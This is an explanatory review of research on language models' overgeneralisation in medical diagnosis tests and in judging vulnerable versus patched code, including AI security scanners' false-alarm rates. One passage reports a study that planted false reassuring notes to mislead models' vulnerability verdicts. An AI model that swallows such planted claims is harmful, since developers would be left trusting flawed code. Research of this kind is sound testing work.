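A similar trend appeared in earlier models and then reversed. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) describes a test with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. As models got better at understanding the puzzles, they gave that answer more often, up to a late version of GPT-3. The first ChatGPT models, which tended to write out their reasoning, then solved most of the puzzles and did better than people. So even if stronger models had been easier to mislead in 2025, the next ones might not be.

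### Close calls

Chen and colleagues wanted cases that a model couldn't solve just by naming the more common disease, so they used only those in which DDXPlus gave the patient's disease and its closest competitor probabilities less than 0.5% apart. But these probabilities already take the symptoms into account. Fansi Tchango and colleagues entered each patient's full symptoms and history into a rule-based diagnostic program, then rescaled its scores to add up to 1. The two diseases in the selected cases were therefore nearly tied even given the patient's full symptoms and history.

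Such a control case is hardly typical of its disease, although Chen and colleagues define it as typical. If the two diseases really are equally likely, even a perfect doctor will name the intended one only about half the time. GPT-5's baseline accuracy of 54% is close to that, so it may be a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge.

However, the program's scores could be wrong. One simulated patient, a 79-year-old woman, had a pneumothorax and a history of one. The program put three heart conditions at the top of her list and pneumothorax last, at 6%. Over the whole dataset, it ranked the simulated disease first for just over 70% of patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two systems on the data to name the disease, and these were right for 97% and 99% of patients. So the evidence in some of the "tied" cases may be clearer than it appears from the scores.

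If a control case is a true tie, the altered case should be easier, because it replaces a fact that favoured the old diagnosis with one that favours the new. A model that keeps the old diagnosis is then harder to excuse, provided the new fact is strong enough evidence. But in the chest pain case, the smoking and the relative's collapsed lung still point towards a pneumothorax. The three judging models had to assess only whether the new diagnosis was "plausible and likely", not whether it was more likely than the old one. A doctor would probably keep both conditions in mind and order a scan. The test accepts only one answer, even though Fansi Tchango and colleagues had built their dataset around lists of possible diagnoses because doctors reason with such lists.

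The simulated patients also have rare diseases far more often than real ones do. To get enough examples, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised the yearly rate of every very rare disease to 10% before drawing patients. A model that favours common diseases will lose marks here, but would often be right with real patients. Trap rates were especially high for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their overlap with more common conditions such as flu and anxiety. With real patients, flu would be a sensible guess at the most likely diagnosis, though a doctor would still want to rule out pulmonary embolism.

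Giving the same pairs to doctors would settle much of this. The four physicians only checked the quality of the pairs, and Chen and colleagues report no scores for physicians who diagnosed the cases without seeing the answers. If experienced doctors also kept the old diagnosis in a quarter of pairs, the edits would probably be too weak to justify a new one. If they did so in only 2% of pairs, GPT-5's 28% would be strong evidence that it overgeneralises.

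### Looking for evidence against a diagnosis

Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program called ECR-Agent that makes a language model check its first impression. The model, Qwen3-32B, begins by naming five candidate diagnoses. Separately, it lists the facts of the case and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned. The program then searches medical databases for findings that would distinguish the candidates. For each candidate *d*, the model also asks what the patient should have if *d* were true, and the program counts expected findings that are missing. Each candidate gets a score,

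*S*(*d*) = *w*₁ × matches − *w*₂ × conflicts − *w*₃ × missing findings,

where the weights *w* set how much each kind of evidence counts. The model makes the final choice with these scores in front of it. Its instructions are to reject any candidate whose essential symptom the patient clearly lacks, and to prefer one with a matching distinctive finding over one with only general support.

ECR-Agent also learns from examples. Chen and colleagues ran it on 853 training cases built in the same way as the test cases. When it got a case wrong, GPT-5 criticised its reasoning, and ECR-Agent could try again up to three times. It stored the successful reasoning and looked up similar cases during the test.

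| Qwen3-32B | Control case right | Both right | Trap rate | Altered case right, if control case right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 40.25% | 11.86% | 43.46% | 29% |
| with the checking procedure | 55.49% | 19.94% | 38.32% | 36% |
| with the procedure and the training cases | 69.49% | 24.21% | 33.75% | 35% |

The trap rate fell by almost ten percentage points and pair accuracy doubled, but much of this improvement came from getting more control cases right. Because of that, the full system repeated the old diagnosis in a larger share of all pairs (23.5%) than Qwen3-32B did alone (17.5%). After a correct control case, the full system got the altered case right 35% of the time, up from 29%.

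The checking procedure accounts for that improvement. The training cases made the model much better at control cases and reduced its trap rate further, but they did not raise the share of altered cases it got right after a correct control case. They mostly replaced repeated diagnoses with other wrong ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the full system, because the extra control cases it solved were probably harder. Still, as when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on examples like those in their test, a better score didn't show that the model had learned the principle.

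ECR-Agent got the chest pain case right, but partly for bad reasons. It wrongly treated the past blood clot as ruling out a pneumothorax. The case mentions no scan, and ECR-Agent also counted that against a pneumothorax but not against an embolism.

When Chen and colleagues tried two systems in which several copies of Qwen3-32B work together, accuracy fell from the 40% baseline to about 30%. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) proposes a system closer to ECR-Agent. It edits a finding in the patient's case and measures how much the model's confidence in each diagnosis changes. This at least tests the right thing, since a diagnosis that rests on a decisive finding should become less certain when that finding is removed.

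### A patient with no brain

Doctors did take a smaller test of the Einstellung effect. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar reflex leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient who takes a blood thinner is unusually drowsy. Blood thinners can cause bleeding in the brain, so the reflex is to order a scan of the head. But this patient was born without a brain and can't have a brain bleed, so the intended answer is to gather more information. GPT-4o got it wrong, arguing that the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording might indicate a bleed.

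In another question, a blood pressure reading is unreliable because it comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed repeating the measurement on the patient's forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this. Other questions give a laboratory value just past the usual threshold for treatment, along with a reason the threshold doesn't apply to the patient. About half of the questions include seeking more information as an option.

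Kim and colleagues included a question in the test only if at least two of three physicians considered it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models available around the end of 2024 did significantly worse: DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%.

In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer models. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, scored 75%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. Models that reason at length before they answer did much better than models that don't, and GPT-5.1 avoided the mistake about the forehead. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models are more easily trapped. However,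 Kim and colleagues have put their questions online, so the training data of some newer models may have included them.

The physicians averaged 66%, which could mean that the questions are good traps or that the answer key is doubtful. On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians disagreed with the key. DeepSeek-R1 consistently chose the key's answer on nine of these 20 and consistently chose another on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguous or mislabelled questions would have produced indecisive answers instead. That is reasonable for ambiguous questions, but if the key were wrong, a capable model would consistently disagree with it. However, they inspected the eight questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 missed, and found no systematic flaw. Claude Opus 4.1 later agreed with the key consistently on 11 of the 20 and disagreed consistently on five,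 which suggests that at least half of them have a defensible answer that most of the physicians overlooked.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients. The test can show that a model gives a habitual answer even when a fact in the case makes that answer absurd, but not how often this would happen in a hospital. The comparison group of five physicians is also small.

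### When the familiar answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options instead of the patient descriptions. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that none of the remaining options was correct, and 68 questions passed. Bedi and colleagues gave both versions of these questions to six models in March and April 2025.

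| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 (33.8 in the article's text) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 (36.8 in the text) |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 (26.5 in the text) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

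The article's table and text give different figures for three of the models. The table lists the models by size of fall, so someone may have sorted the numbers without moving the labels to match. Either way, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two that reason at length before answering, fell least.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have scored the same on both versions, because the medicine hadn't changed. This is too strict, because some models may avoid such options, and the study had no control questions to check for that. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen. But a general reluctance to pick this option wouldn't explain why the models differed so much. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the models that don't reason at length both got 63 of the original questions right, but DeepSeek-R1 got 57 of the altered ones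 right and the other model got 40. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better at rejecting plausible wrong answers, or at least more willing to reject them.

Ethics cases have familiar answers too. In a study that Mount Sinai in New York described in July 2025, Shelly Soffer and colleagues removed the conflict from well-known ethical dilemmas. In the usual version of one case, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child for religious reasons. In the changed version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many of the models still recommended overriding a refusal.

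They also altered a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on an injured boy because "he's my son". In the original, the boy's father was in the accident with him, and the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when told that the surgeon was the boy's father. Caution or a different weighing of evidence probably doesn't explain either mistake, since both contradict information plainly given in the case. Mount Sinai's account doesn't include how often the mistakes happened, so they are better evidence that models can make them than that models usually do.

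### Tests from 2026

Much of the later evidence also shows that models keep giving familiar answers. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (August 2026) reports a test of 28 models on whether a drug warning applies to a patient after edits to the patient's details make it start or stop applying. For instance, if a drug is dangerous only in pregnancy, the warning should disappear once the patient is no longer pregnant. The models were right 57.7% of the time when a warning should appear and 37.1% when it should disappear, and 25 of the 28 had this imbalance. Average pair accuracy was only 20.0%.

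Some of the errors are clear overgeneralisations. Medical models often named a real risk but applied it too broadly, or missed an exception that depends on why the patient takes the drug. The imbalance is less clear evidence of overgeneralisation, because a cautious doctor might also be quicker to give a warning than to withdraw one. The average over 28 models also hides large differences. On the questions with altered details, commercial models averaged 56.2%, general models 45.5% and medical models 38.3%.

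A model that can identify the fact that decides a case should be able to change the answer by editing that fact. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to edit exam cases as little as possible so that a different answer became correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma, Google's medical model, succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and the other five about one time in six. In most failures, the edit didn't change the right answer, so the model had apparently picked a detail that wasn't decisive. In other failures, the model rewrote too much of the case. The task requires writing as well as diagnosis, so a model that fails it might still recognise the decisive fact in a case someone else has written.

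Rewording a case can also change a model's diagnosis when the clinical facts stay the same. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 exam cases in a neutral clinical voice and in voices that reflect a patient's social or cultural background. Models were less accurate with the patients' voices. In one case, 8 of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia, from the clinical version, but 8 of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations, from the cultural version. The accuracy gap didn't depend on the length of the retelling and appeared even when the retelling included the whole original case, so the voice itself seems to have acted as a surface cue.

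Real diagnosis usually happens in stages, as new facts arrive. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested models this way on 181 cases. When a model had a wrong diagnosis and received a new fact, its next diagnosis was also wrong in 272 of 330 instances. Not every new fact was decisive, so some of this persistence was reasonable. The models dropped a correct diagnosis in only 16 of the 275 steps that began with one.

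Comparisons with doctors also show a gap between models' medical knowledge and their ability to apply it to a patient. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, published in September 2026, compared models and physicians on the same prenatal diagnosis exam. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right when asked to match related items. On questions about individual patients, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician, although the models' overall scores matched or exceeded those of a mid-career physician. Questions about patients require more steps than matching questions, so reliance on resemblance may not fully explain the gap. But the chief physician did better on the same questions, so they were not simply too hard or too ambiguous for an expert.

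## Do models recognise vulnerable code or code that looks vulnerable?

Most language models give the same verdict on a vulnerable function and its repaired version when shown the two separately. In a test from September 2026, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, judged both versions correctly in only 6% to 25% of pairs. Their verdicts evidently depend mostly on the code the two versions share, as we would expect if the models judge code by its resemblance to vulnerable code. But a single function doesn't always contain enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable, and the researchers did not give the same pairs to human experts.

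### A patch as a minimal pair

Developers usually change as little as they can when they fix a security hole, often only a line or two, and the function keeps its name, purpose and style. The versions before and after the fix therefore make a natural minimal pair, and researchers can collect thousands of these pairs from the public histories of open-source projects. They don't have to invent the edits, as Chen and colleagues did for their patients, and the correct answers come from people who knew the code.

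Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, use a pair from gpac, a free program for processing video. One of its functions takes a number from a video file and looks up the entry with that number in a table. This is a simplified version of the vulnerable code, with a table of 256 entries:

```c
if (pps_id > 255)
  return -1;
pps = &table[pps_id];
```

And this is the code after the fix:

```c
if ((pps_id < 0) || (pps_id > 255))
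  return -1;
pps = &table[pps_id];
```

The table's entries are numbered 0 to 255. The old code rejects numbers that are too large but accepts negative ones, so a file containing −1 could make the program use the memory before the table. Both versions check the number before using it, so a judge who had learned only to look for a missing check would call both safe. A judge who distrusts every table lookup would call both dangerous. To classify both versions correctly, a judge has to work out which numbers pass the check in each.

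Patches aren't perfect minimal pairs. A developer who fixes a vulnerability may tidy up other functions in the same patch, and a collection may then list those as vulnerable too. The repaired function may also have another, unnoticed flaw. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found 20% to 71% of the labels in earlier collections were wrong.

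### The first paired scores

Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme provided some of the early evidence by studying detectors built on an older kind of language model. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that these detectors relied heavily on features unrelated to the flaw, such as variable names and statements that never run, and failed to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones.

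*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) then introduced PrimeVul, a collection that many later studies have used. It includes 5,480 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. To avoid wrong labels, Ding and colleagues counted a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or the public description of the flaw pointed to it.

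PrimeVul also has a much larger unpaired test set, in which only 695 of 25,911 functions are vulnerable. A judge who called every function safe would be right 97.3% of the time. StarCoder2, a model that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul's examples, was right 97.0% of the time. It got both versions right in 2.3% of the pairs and called both safe in 88.3%.

OpenAI's larger models did somewhat better on the pairs, but not as well as guessing.

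| Model and prompt | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4, with two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

GPT-3.5 called almost everything safe, while GPT-4 called most things vulnerable. Pair accuracy alone doesn't show whether either model noticed the patch. A judge who flags functions at random, at any rate, will on average get as many pairs reversed as correct. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones to get the net score in the last column, which would average zero for such a judge. GPT-4's net score when thinking step by step was 4.6 percentage points, so the patch influenced its verdicts, but only slightly.

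### Have newer models improved?

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven newer models on pairs of functions from six collections, including PrimeVul. They asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict. These are the results for their largest test, 1,000 pairs in C and C++.

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Wrong way round | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
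| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 |

All seven net scores are positive, but the models still gave both versions the same verdict in most pairs. On a sample of PrimeVul's own pairs, they got between 7% and 18% right, hardly different from GPT-4's 12.9% two years earlier. Most of these collections are older than the models and may have been in their training data, which makes the low scores more striking. Stronger models have come out since, and the test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which did so well on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions.

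The F1 score, a more common measure, would have hidden this problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of flaws that a model catches. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 score in five of the six collections, and it scored 67% on the 1,000 pairs. But half of the functions in these pairs are vulnerable, so a model that flagged every function would also score 67%, with a precision of 50% and all of the flaws caught. Across all the results, F1 scores rose and fell with how often a model flagged both versions, and were almost unrelated to how many pairs it got right.

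Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models on the same 1,000 pairs. For 37 of all 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to rule out that the patch had no effect. Sixty-four of the 68 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have by flagging functions at random at their usual rate. So something in the shared code pushes a model towards "vulnerable" or "safe", and the patch seldom changes the verdict.

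Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether the functions contain enough information to tell which version is vulnerable. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a signal in a model's internal activity as it processes the code. When the two versions were about the same length, a typical probe ranked the vulnerable one as more dangerous in 78% of pairs. The verdicts of the six models they checked, scored the same way but on all pairs, did so in only 50% to 57%. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about which version is vulnerable that their verdicts don't reflect.

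However, the probes may have learned to detect a surface cue, the presence of added checks, rather than whether code is safe. Patches usually add code, and when a patch removed code instead, the typical probe did little better than chance, at 55%. The probe results therefore don't prove that the models represent the flaw itself.

### Does training on patches help?

If models confuse vulnerable functions with patched ones because they have rarely seen the two side by side, training on such pairs should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with a framework called TrapEval. They fine-tuned five open Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training them further on examples of a single task.

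Huang and colleagues used two training sets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One set added 19,418 patched versions of those functions, and the other added 19,418 unrelated harmless functions. The researchers also varied the answers that the models learned to give. Some models learned to give only a verdict, while others learned from examples to write out their reasoning first. GPT-5.4 wrote those examples after seeing the correct verdict and the developers' description of the fix.

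These are the averages for the five models. The second-to-last column is the share of flaws caught minus the false positive rate, which equals the net score for complete pairs.

| Harmless code in training | Harmless code in the test | Written reasoning | Flaws caught | False positive rate | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | unrelated | no | 83.4% | 24.7% | 58.7 | 82.3% |
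| unrelated | unrelated | yes | 58.2% | 25.6% | 32.6 | 64.9% |
| unrelated | patched | no | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 | 72.6% |
| unrelated | patched | yes | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.5 | 59.4% |
| patched | patched | no | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 | 65.0% |
| patched | patched | yes | 52.4% | 46.9% | 5.5 | 55.8% |
| patched | unrelated | no | 76.2% | 75.7% | 0.5 | 65.6% |
| patched | unrelated | yes | 53.2% | 51.1% | 2.1 | 54.7% |

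Models trained on unrelated code, without reasoning, could tell vulnerable functions from unrelated ones fairly well, but they flagged 94.6% of the patched functions as vulnerable. Their F1 score on that test was about 73%, the same as they would have scored by flagging every function.

Part of that result may come from memorisation. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so these models should have caught about the same share in both tests, but they caught 97% in one and 83% in the other. A likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts separately. Most of the vulnerable functions in the patch test would then have been in these models' training data, and the patched versions would be near-copies of functions the models had learned to call vulnerable. The models would still be judging the patched versions by resemblance, but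 to particular functions they had seen in training rather than to vulnerable code in general.

Training on patches helped only a little. The false positive rate on patched code fell to 61%, but the models also caught fewer flaws, so the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate rose from 2.7 to 9.5 points. When the test used unrelated harmless code, the same models flagged three-quarters of everything. A model that had learned what makes code vulnerable should have found the unrelated code easier to recognise as safe than the patched code.

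Qwen3-8B's scores before fine-tuning support the same conclusion. Although it could already write out its reasoning, it caught 28% of the flaws and flagged 25% of the patched functions. After training on patches with written reasoning, it caught 49% of the flaws and flagged 43% of the patched functions. Its F1 score rose by 16 points, mainly because it flagged more functions of both kinds.

Wrong labels may have limited the models' performance. Huang and colleagues merged PrimeVul with two less accurate collections, and report only that more than half of the labels in each are correct. If a function labelled vulnerable was actually harmless, a model can learn nothing about vulnerabilities from its patch. The experiment also covered only small models. Huang and colleagues doubt that larger ones would avoid the problem, but did not test any.

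### Does written reasoning help?

Written reasoning reduced false alarms on patched code, most of all for the models trained on unrelated code, whose false positive rate fell from 95% to 56%. But the share of flaws those models caught fell almost as much, from 97% to 60%. For the models trained on patches, reasoning narrowed the gap between the two rates. So reasoning mostly made the models flag less code, and hardly improved their ability to distinguish flawed code from patched code. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model which can't complete an argument for a flaw calls the code safe by default.

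Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Huang and colleagues rewrote the test functions in seven ways that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming the function, adding comments or inserting a block that can never run. The F1 scores of models without reasoning fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points, while those of models with it mostly fell by about one point or less, and sometimes rose. Even the larger drops are modest compared with the gap between scores on unrelated code and on patched code. The models' main problem is ignoring changes that matter, which a test using these rewrites can't detect.

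In a third test, Huang and colleagues measured how similar the two versions of a function were using CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, structure and data flow of two pieces of code. Without reasoning, models did better when the versions differed more. Qwen3-8B, for example, correctly judged 54% of the functions in nearly identical pairs and 64% in the least similar ones.

Huang and colleagues present this as a sign that the models use the amount of changed text as a cue, but the correlations between similarity and performance were tiny. They ranged from −0.03 to −0.07, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect one, so textual distance accounts for at most about half a percent of the variation in performance (the square of −0.07). Larger changes are also easier for anyone to spot, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The models with reasoning showed no detectable correlation, but their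 scores were too low throughout to leave much room for one. This test therefore adds almost nothing to the case that the models go by resemblance, for which the false alarms on patched code are much better evidence.

### Overgeneralisation or missing information?

All these tests show a model one function at a time. Ding and colleagues warned in 2024 that this "may be asking an impossible question", because the answer can depend on other functions, as it did in the curl example. If another function has already rejected negative numbers, the old gpac code is harmless, and a model that flags it might be reasoning well from too little information.

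In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran five specialised detectors that use a language model, two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) and four conventional analysers on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. To find out why the tools raised false alarms, two of the researchers examined 355 warnings by hand and drew up categories of causes. Codex then sorted 5,896 false alarms into these categories, and it named the right cause in 88% of the sample that the researchers checked.

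Overall, the study found that 63.33% of the false alarms came from misclassified program points, where the tool mistook a harmless operation for one that could cause the flaw, and 14.60% came from missing context across functions. These totals include the conventional analysers, which don't use a language model. Adding up the results for each tool shows that the proportions differ between the conventional analysers and the tools that use a language model.

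| Main cause of the false alarm | Tools with a language model | Conventional analysers | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| misclassified a harmless operation | 3,008 (75%) | 726 (38%) | 3,734 (63%) |
| lost track of the code across functions | 330 (8%) | 531 (28%) | 861 (15%) |
| overlooked a check or clean-up step | 362 (9%) | 181 (10%) | 543 (9%) |
| followed an impossible route through the code | 188 (5%) | 213 (11%) | 401 (7%) |
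| other | 120 (3%) | 237 (13%) | 357 (6%) |
| total | 4,008 | 1,888 | 5,896 |

Many of the misclassified operations look like overgeneralisation. One tool examined a program with a variable called `new`, which in C++ is the command that reserves memory. The model relied on the name, a surface cue, so it took the variable for freshly reserved memory and warned that it might be empty. Another tool, IRIS, asks a language model which operations in a project could be dangerous if an attacker controlled the data. The model included `Map.put`, a routine Java operation that stores a value in a table, and this one mistake led to many false alarms.

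But the label covers any harmless operation that a tool took for a dangerous one, whatever the reason. A model may not know what an unfamiliar function does, which is ignorance rather than overgeneralisation. The 75% is also inflated, because Li and colleagues gave each false alarm only one main cause and checked for misclassified operations first. More than half of the 3,008 cases also come from a single tool, IRIS running on the old GPT-4. Among the other tools that use a language model, the share is 64%. Misclassified operations are still by far the most common cause, but we can't tell from this how many of the mistakes came from resemblance.

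Overlooking a check is closer to the mistake in the curl report. The decisive fact is in the tool's input or easy to find, but the tool still gives the answer that fits the typical case. This error too can have other causes, since a model may detect a check but misinterpret what it does.

A tool can miss context that shows code is safe, either because it can't reach that context or because it doesn't look for it. Many tools follow a chain of function calls for only a few steps, so they may never reach the code that makes an operation safe. Claude Code can open any file in the project, but it doesn't always check the relevant code. In one case, it reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could stop early without releasing memory it had reserved. It hadn't checked the calling function, which released the memory afterwards. Of Claude Code's 103 false alarms, 20 came from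 missing context and 43 from misclassified operations.

Hand-written rules can overgeneralise as well. CodeQL, a conventional analyser, produced 6,345 warnings about one type of flaw in gpac. Of these, 4,827 were about code that used the result of a function without checking that it wasn't empty. The rule behind these warnings is right about most projects, but gpac's developers had made sure that these functions never return an empty result, so the warnings were wrong.

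Lack of information better explains missed flaws. Li and colleagues also tested the agents on known flaws, 50 of which were memory leaks. Codex found 34 and Claude Code found 40. Both missed a leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines, where the code reserved memory with `nlmsg_new`, a function specific to that project, instead of a familiar one such as `malloc`. When Li and colleagues told the agents which functions in each project reserve and release memory, Codex found 45 leaks and Claude Code found 48. The agents evidently knew what a leak is, and most of their misses came from unfamiliar function names.

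### Right about the lines, wrong about the function

More information doesn't always help, however. Liu and Gao built a program that lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one, and anything the function fails to guarantee. For the gpac code, the notes would include the fact that nothing rules out a negative number. Liu and Gao gave notes like these to two configurations of DeepSeek's models, and accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The notes cover one function at a time, so they can't replace missing context from elsewhere in the program. But if the models had been misreading the function itself, accurate notes should have made more difference.

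An earlier trial suggests that misreading the code was rarely the problem. In it, deepseek-chat judged 30 pairs from PrimeVul and got both versions right in 10. Liu and Gao read its answers but did not count the errors. Their impression was that its statements about particular lines were almost always correct, and that its mistakes were omissions and wrong verdicts.

They did count errors in an easier task, predicting the output of short Python programs. None of the model's 337 claims about the structure of the programs was wrong. Errors occurred only in claims about what happened in a particular run, such as how many times a loop repeated, and even there they were rare.

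Huang and colleagues found weaker reasoning in their own models. In the reasoning behind false alarms, the most distinctive errors were misreading the order in which code runs and misunderstanding what standard functions do. For one Qwen model, these two errors accounted for about half of the false alarms on patched code, but only 11% of the missed flaws. This finding and the earlier one may both be right, because Huang and colleagues' models were small and specially trained. Another language model also sorted their errors, by comparing each explanation with GPT-5.4's.

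If deepseek-chat can read code correctly, getting it to use what it reads should improve its verdicts. Liu and Gao tested this by planting false notes, some claiming that a missing check was present. These false reassurances made several models detect fewer real flaws. But when Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate call only to compare each note with the code, it refuted about three-quarters of the false reassurances. It had an ability that it didn't reliably use, like the versions of RoBERTa that had learned a grammatical rule but followed a surface one.

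Changing the instructions within the same prompt did not reliably help. Presenting the reassurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the functions Liu and Gao had used to choose this method, but by 8 points on new functions, a gain that could have been due to chance.

They then moved the checking into a separate call and showed the model which notes the code contradicted before it gave its verdict. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on vulnerable functions with false reassurances. It did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, improved only from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance, and it disputed the notes no more often than before.

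## How often are AI security reports false alarms in practice?

In September 2025, only about 15% of the vulnerabilities that two popular coding agents reported in real web applications actually existed. In the best-documented scans of 2026, most of the reports that people checked pointed to a real fault in the code, but the models still often overstated how serious a flaw was or mistook an ordinary bug for a vulnerability. Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from tools that run the code to test each suspected flaw, so it doesn't show that the models' initial suspicions became much more accurate.

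### What an "86% false positive rate" means

Controlled tests on patched code usually show a model one function at a time. In practice, a tool searches a whole project and lists findings, each of which someone has to check. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes an early check of such findings. Semgrep sells code scanners, so it has a commercial interest in showing where coding agents fall short.

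Researchers asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4, and Codex, running OpenAI's o4-mini, to search 11 open-source Python applications for six types of flaw. They then checked all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code reported 330 flaws, of which 46 were real (14%), and Codex reported 115, of which 21 were real (18%).

Semgrep calls the other 86% and 82% the agents' false positive rates, but these figures are one minus precision. The actual false positive rates are unknown because nobody counted the places in these applications where one of the six flaws could have occurred but didn't. If there were 10,000 such places, Claude Code's 284 false alarms would give it a false positive rate of 2.8%, and its precision would still be 14%.

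Precision also differed widely between applications. In one application, all ten of Claude Code's reports of missing permission checks were correct, but in the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 were.

Some of the errors look like overgeneralisation. In SQL injection, an attacker slips commands into text that a program passes to its database. Only 2 of Claude Code's 38 reports of this flaw were correct, and it often advised developers to rewrite queries that were already safe. It also missed code elsewhere in the application that made the input harmless. But the prompt may also have contributed to the errors, because in it the agents were told that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of the type in question, and were asked to find every one. An agent that believed this had good reason to report its best guesses.

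### Has precision risen to 70%?

Semgrep tested newer models in *3.5x more true positives* (2026). In this table, recall is the share of known flaws that a system found.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Security | 63.6% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Semgrep's own product | 69.4% | 43.5% |

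Newer models are probably more precise, but we can't tell by how much from Semgrep's two tests. Precision was 14% in the 2025 test and 71% in the 2026 test, nine months later, but the tests differed in almost every way. In 2025, Semgrep's researchers checked whatever the agents reported in applications whose flaws nobody had listed. In 2026, they scored the models on projects where they had already established which flaws existed. If those projects had more flaws, precision would be higher even if the models hadn't changed. The prompts also differed. The old one told the agents that flaws were there, while the new one, which Semgrep had tuned, described common patterns and listed things to skip.

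The low recall seems to come mostly from code the model never examines. According to Semgrep, a model left to explore a project overlooks up to 90% of the project's endpoints, the places where requests from outside enter the program. Semgrep's product uses conventional analysis to list the endpoints, then has the model examine them one at a time. This more than tripled recall and left precision about the same, which suggests that Opus 4.8's precision did not come merely from reporting only the most obvious flaws. Semgrep has an interest in this result because it favors its own product.

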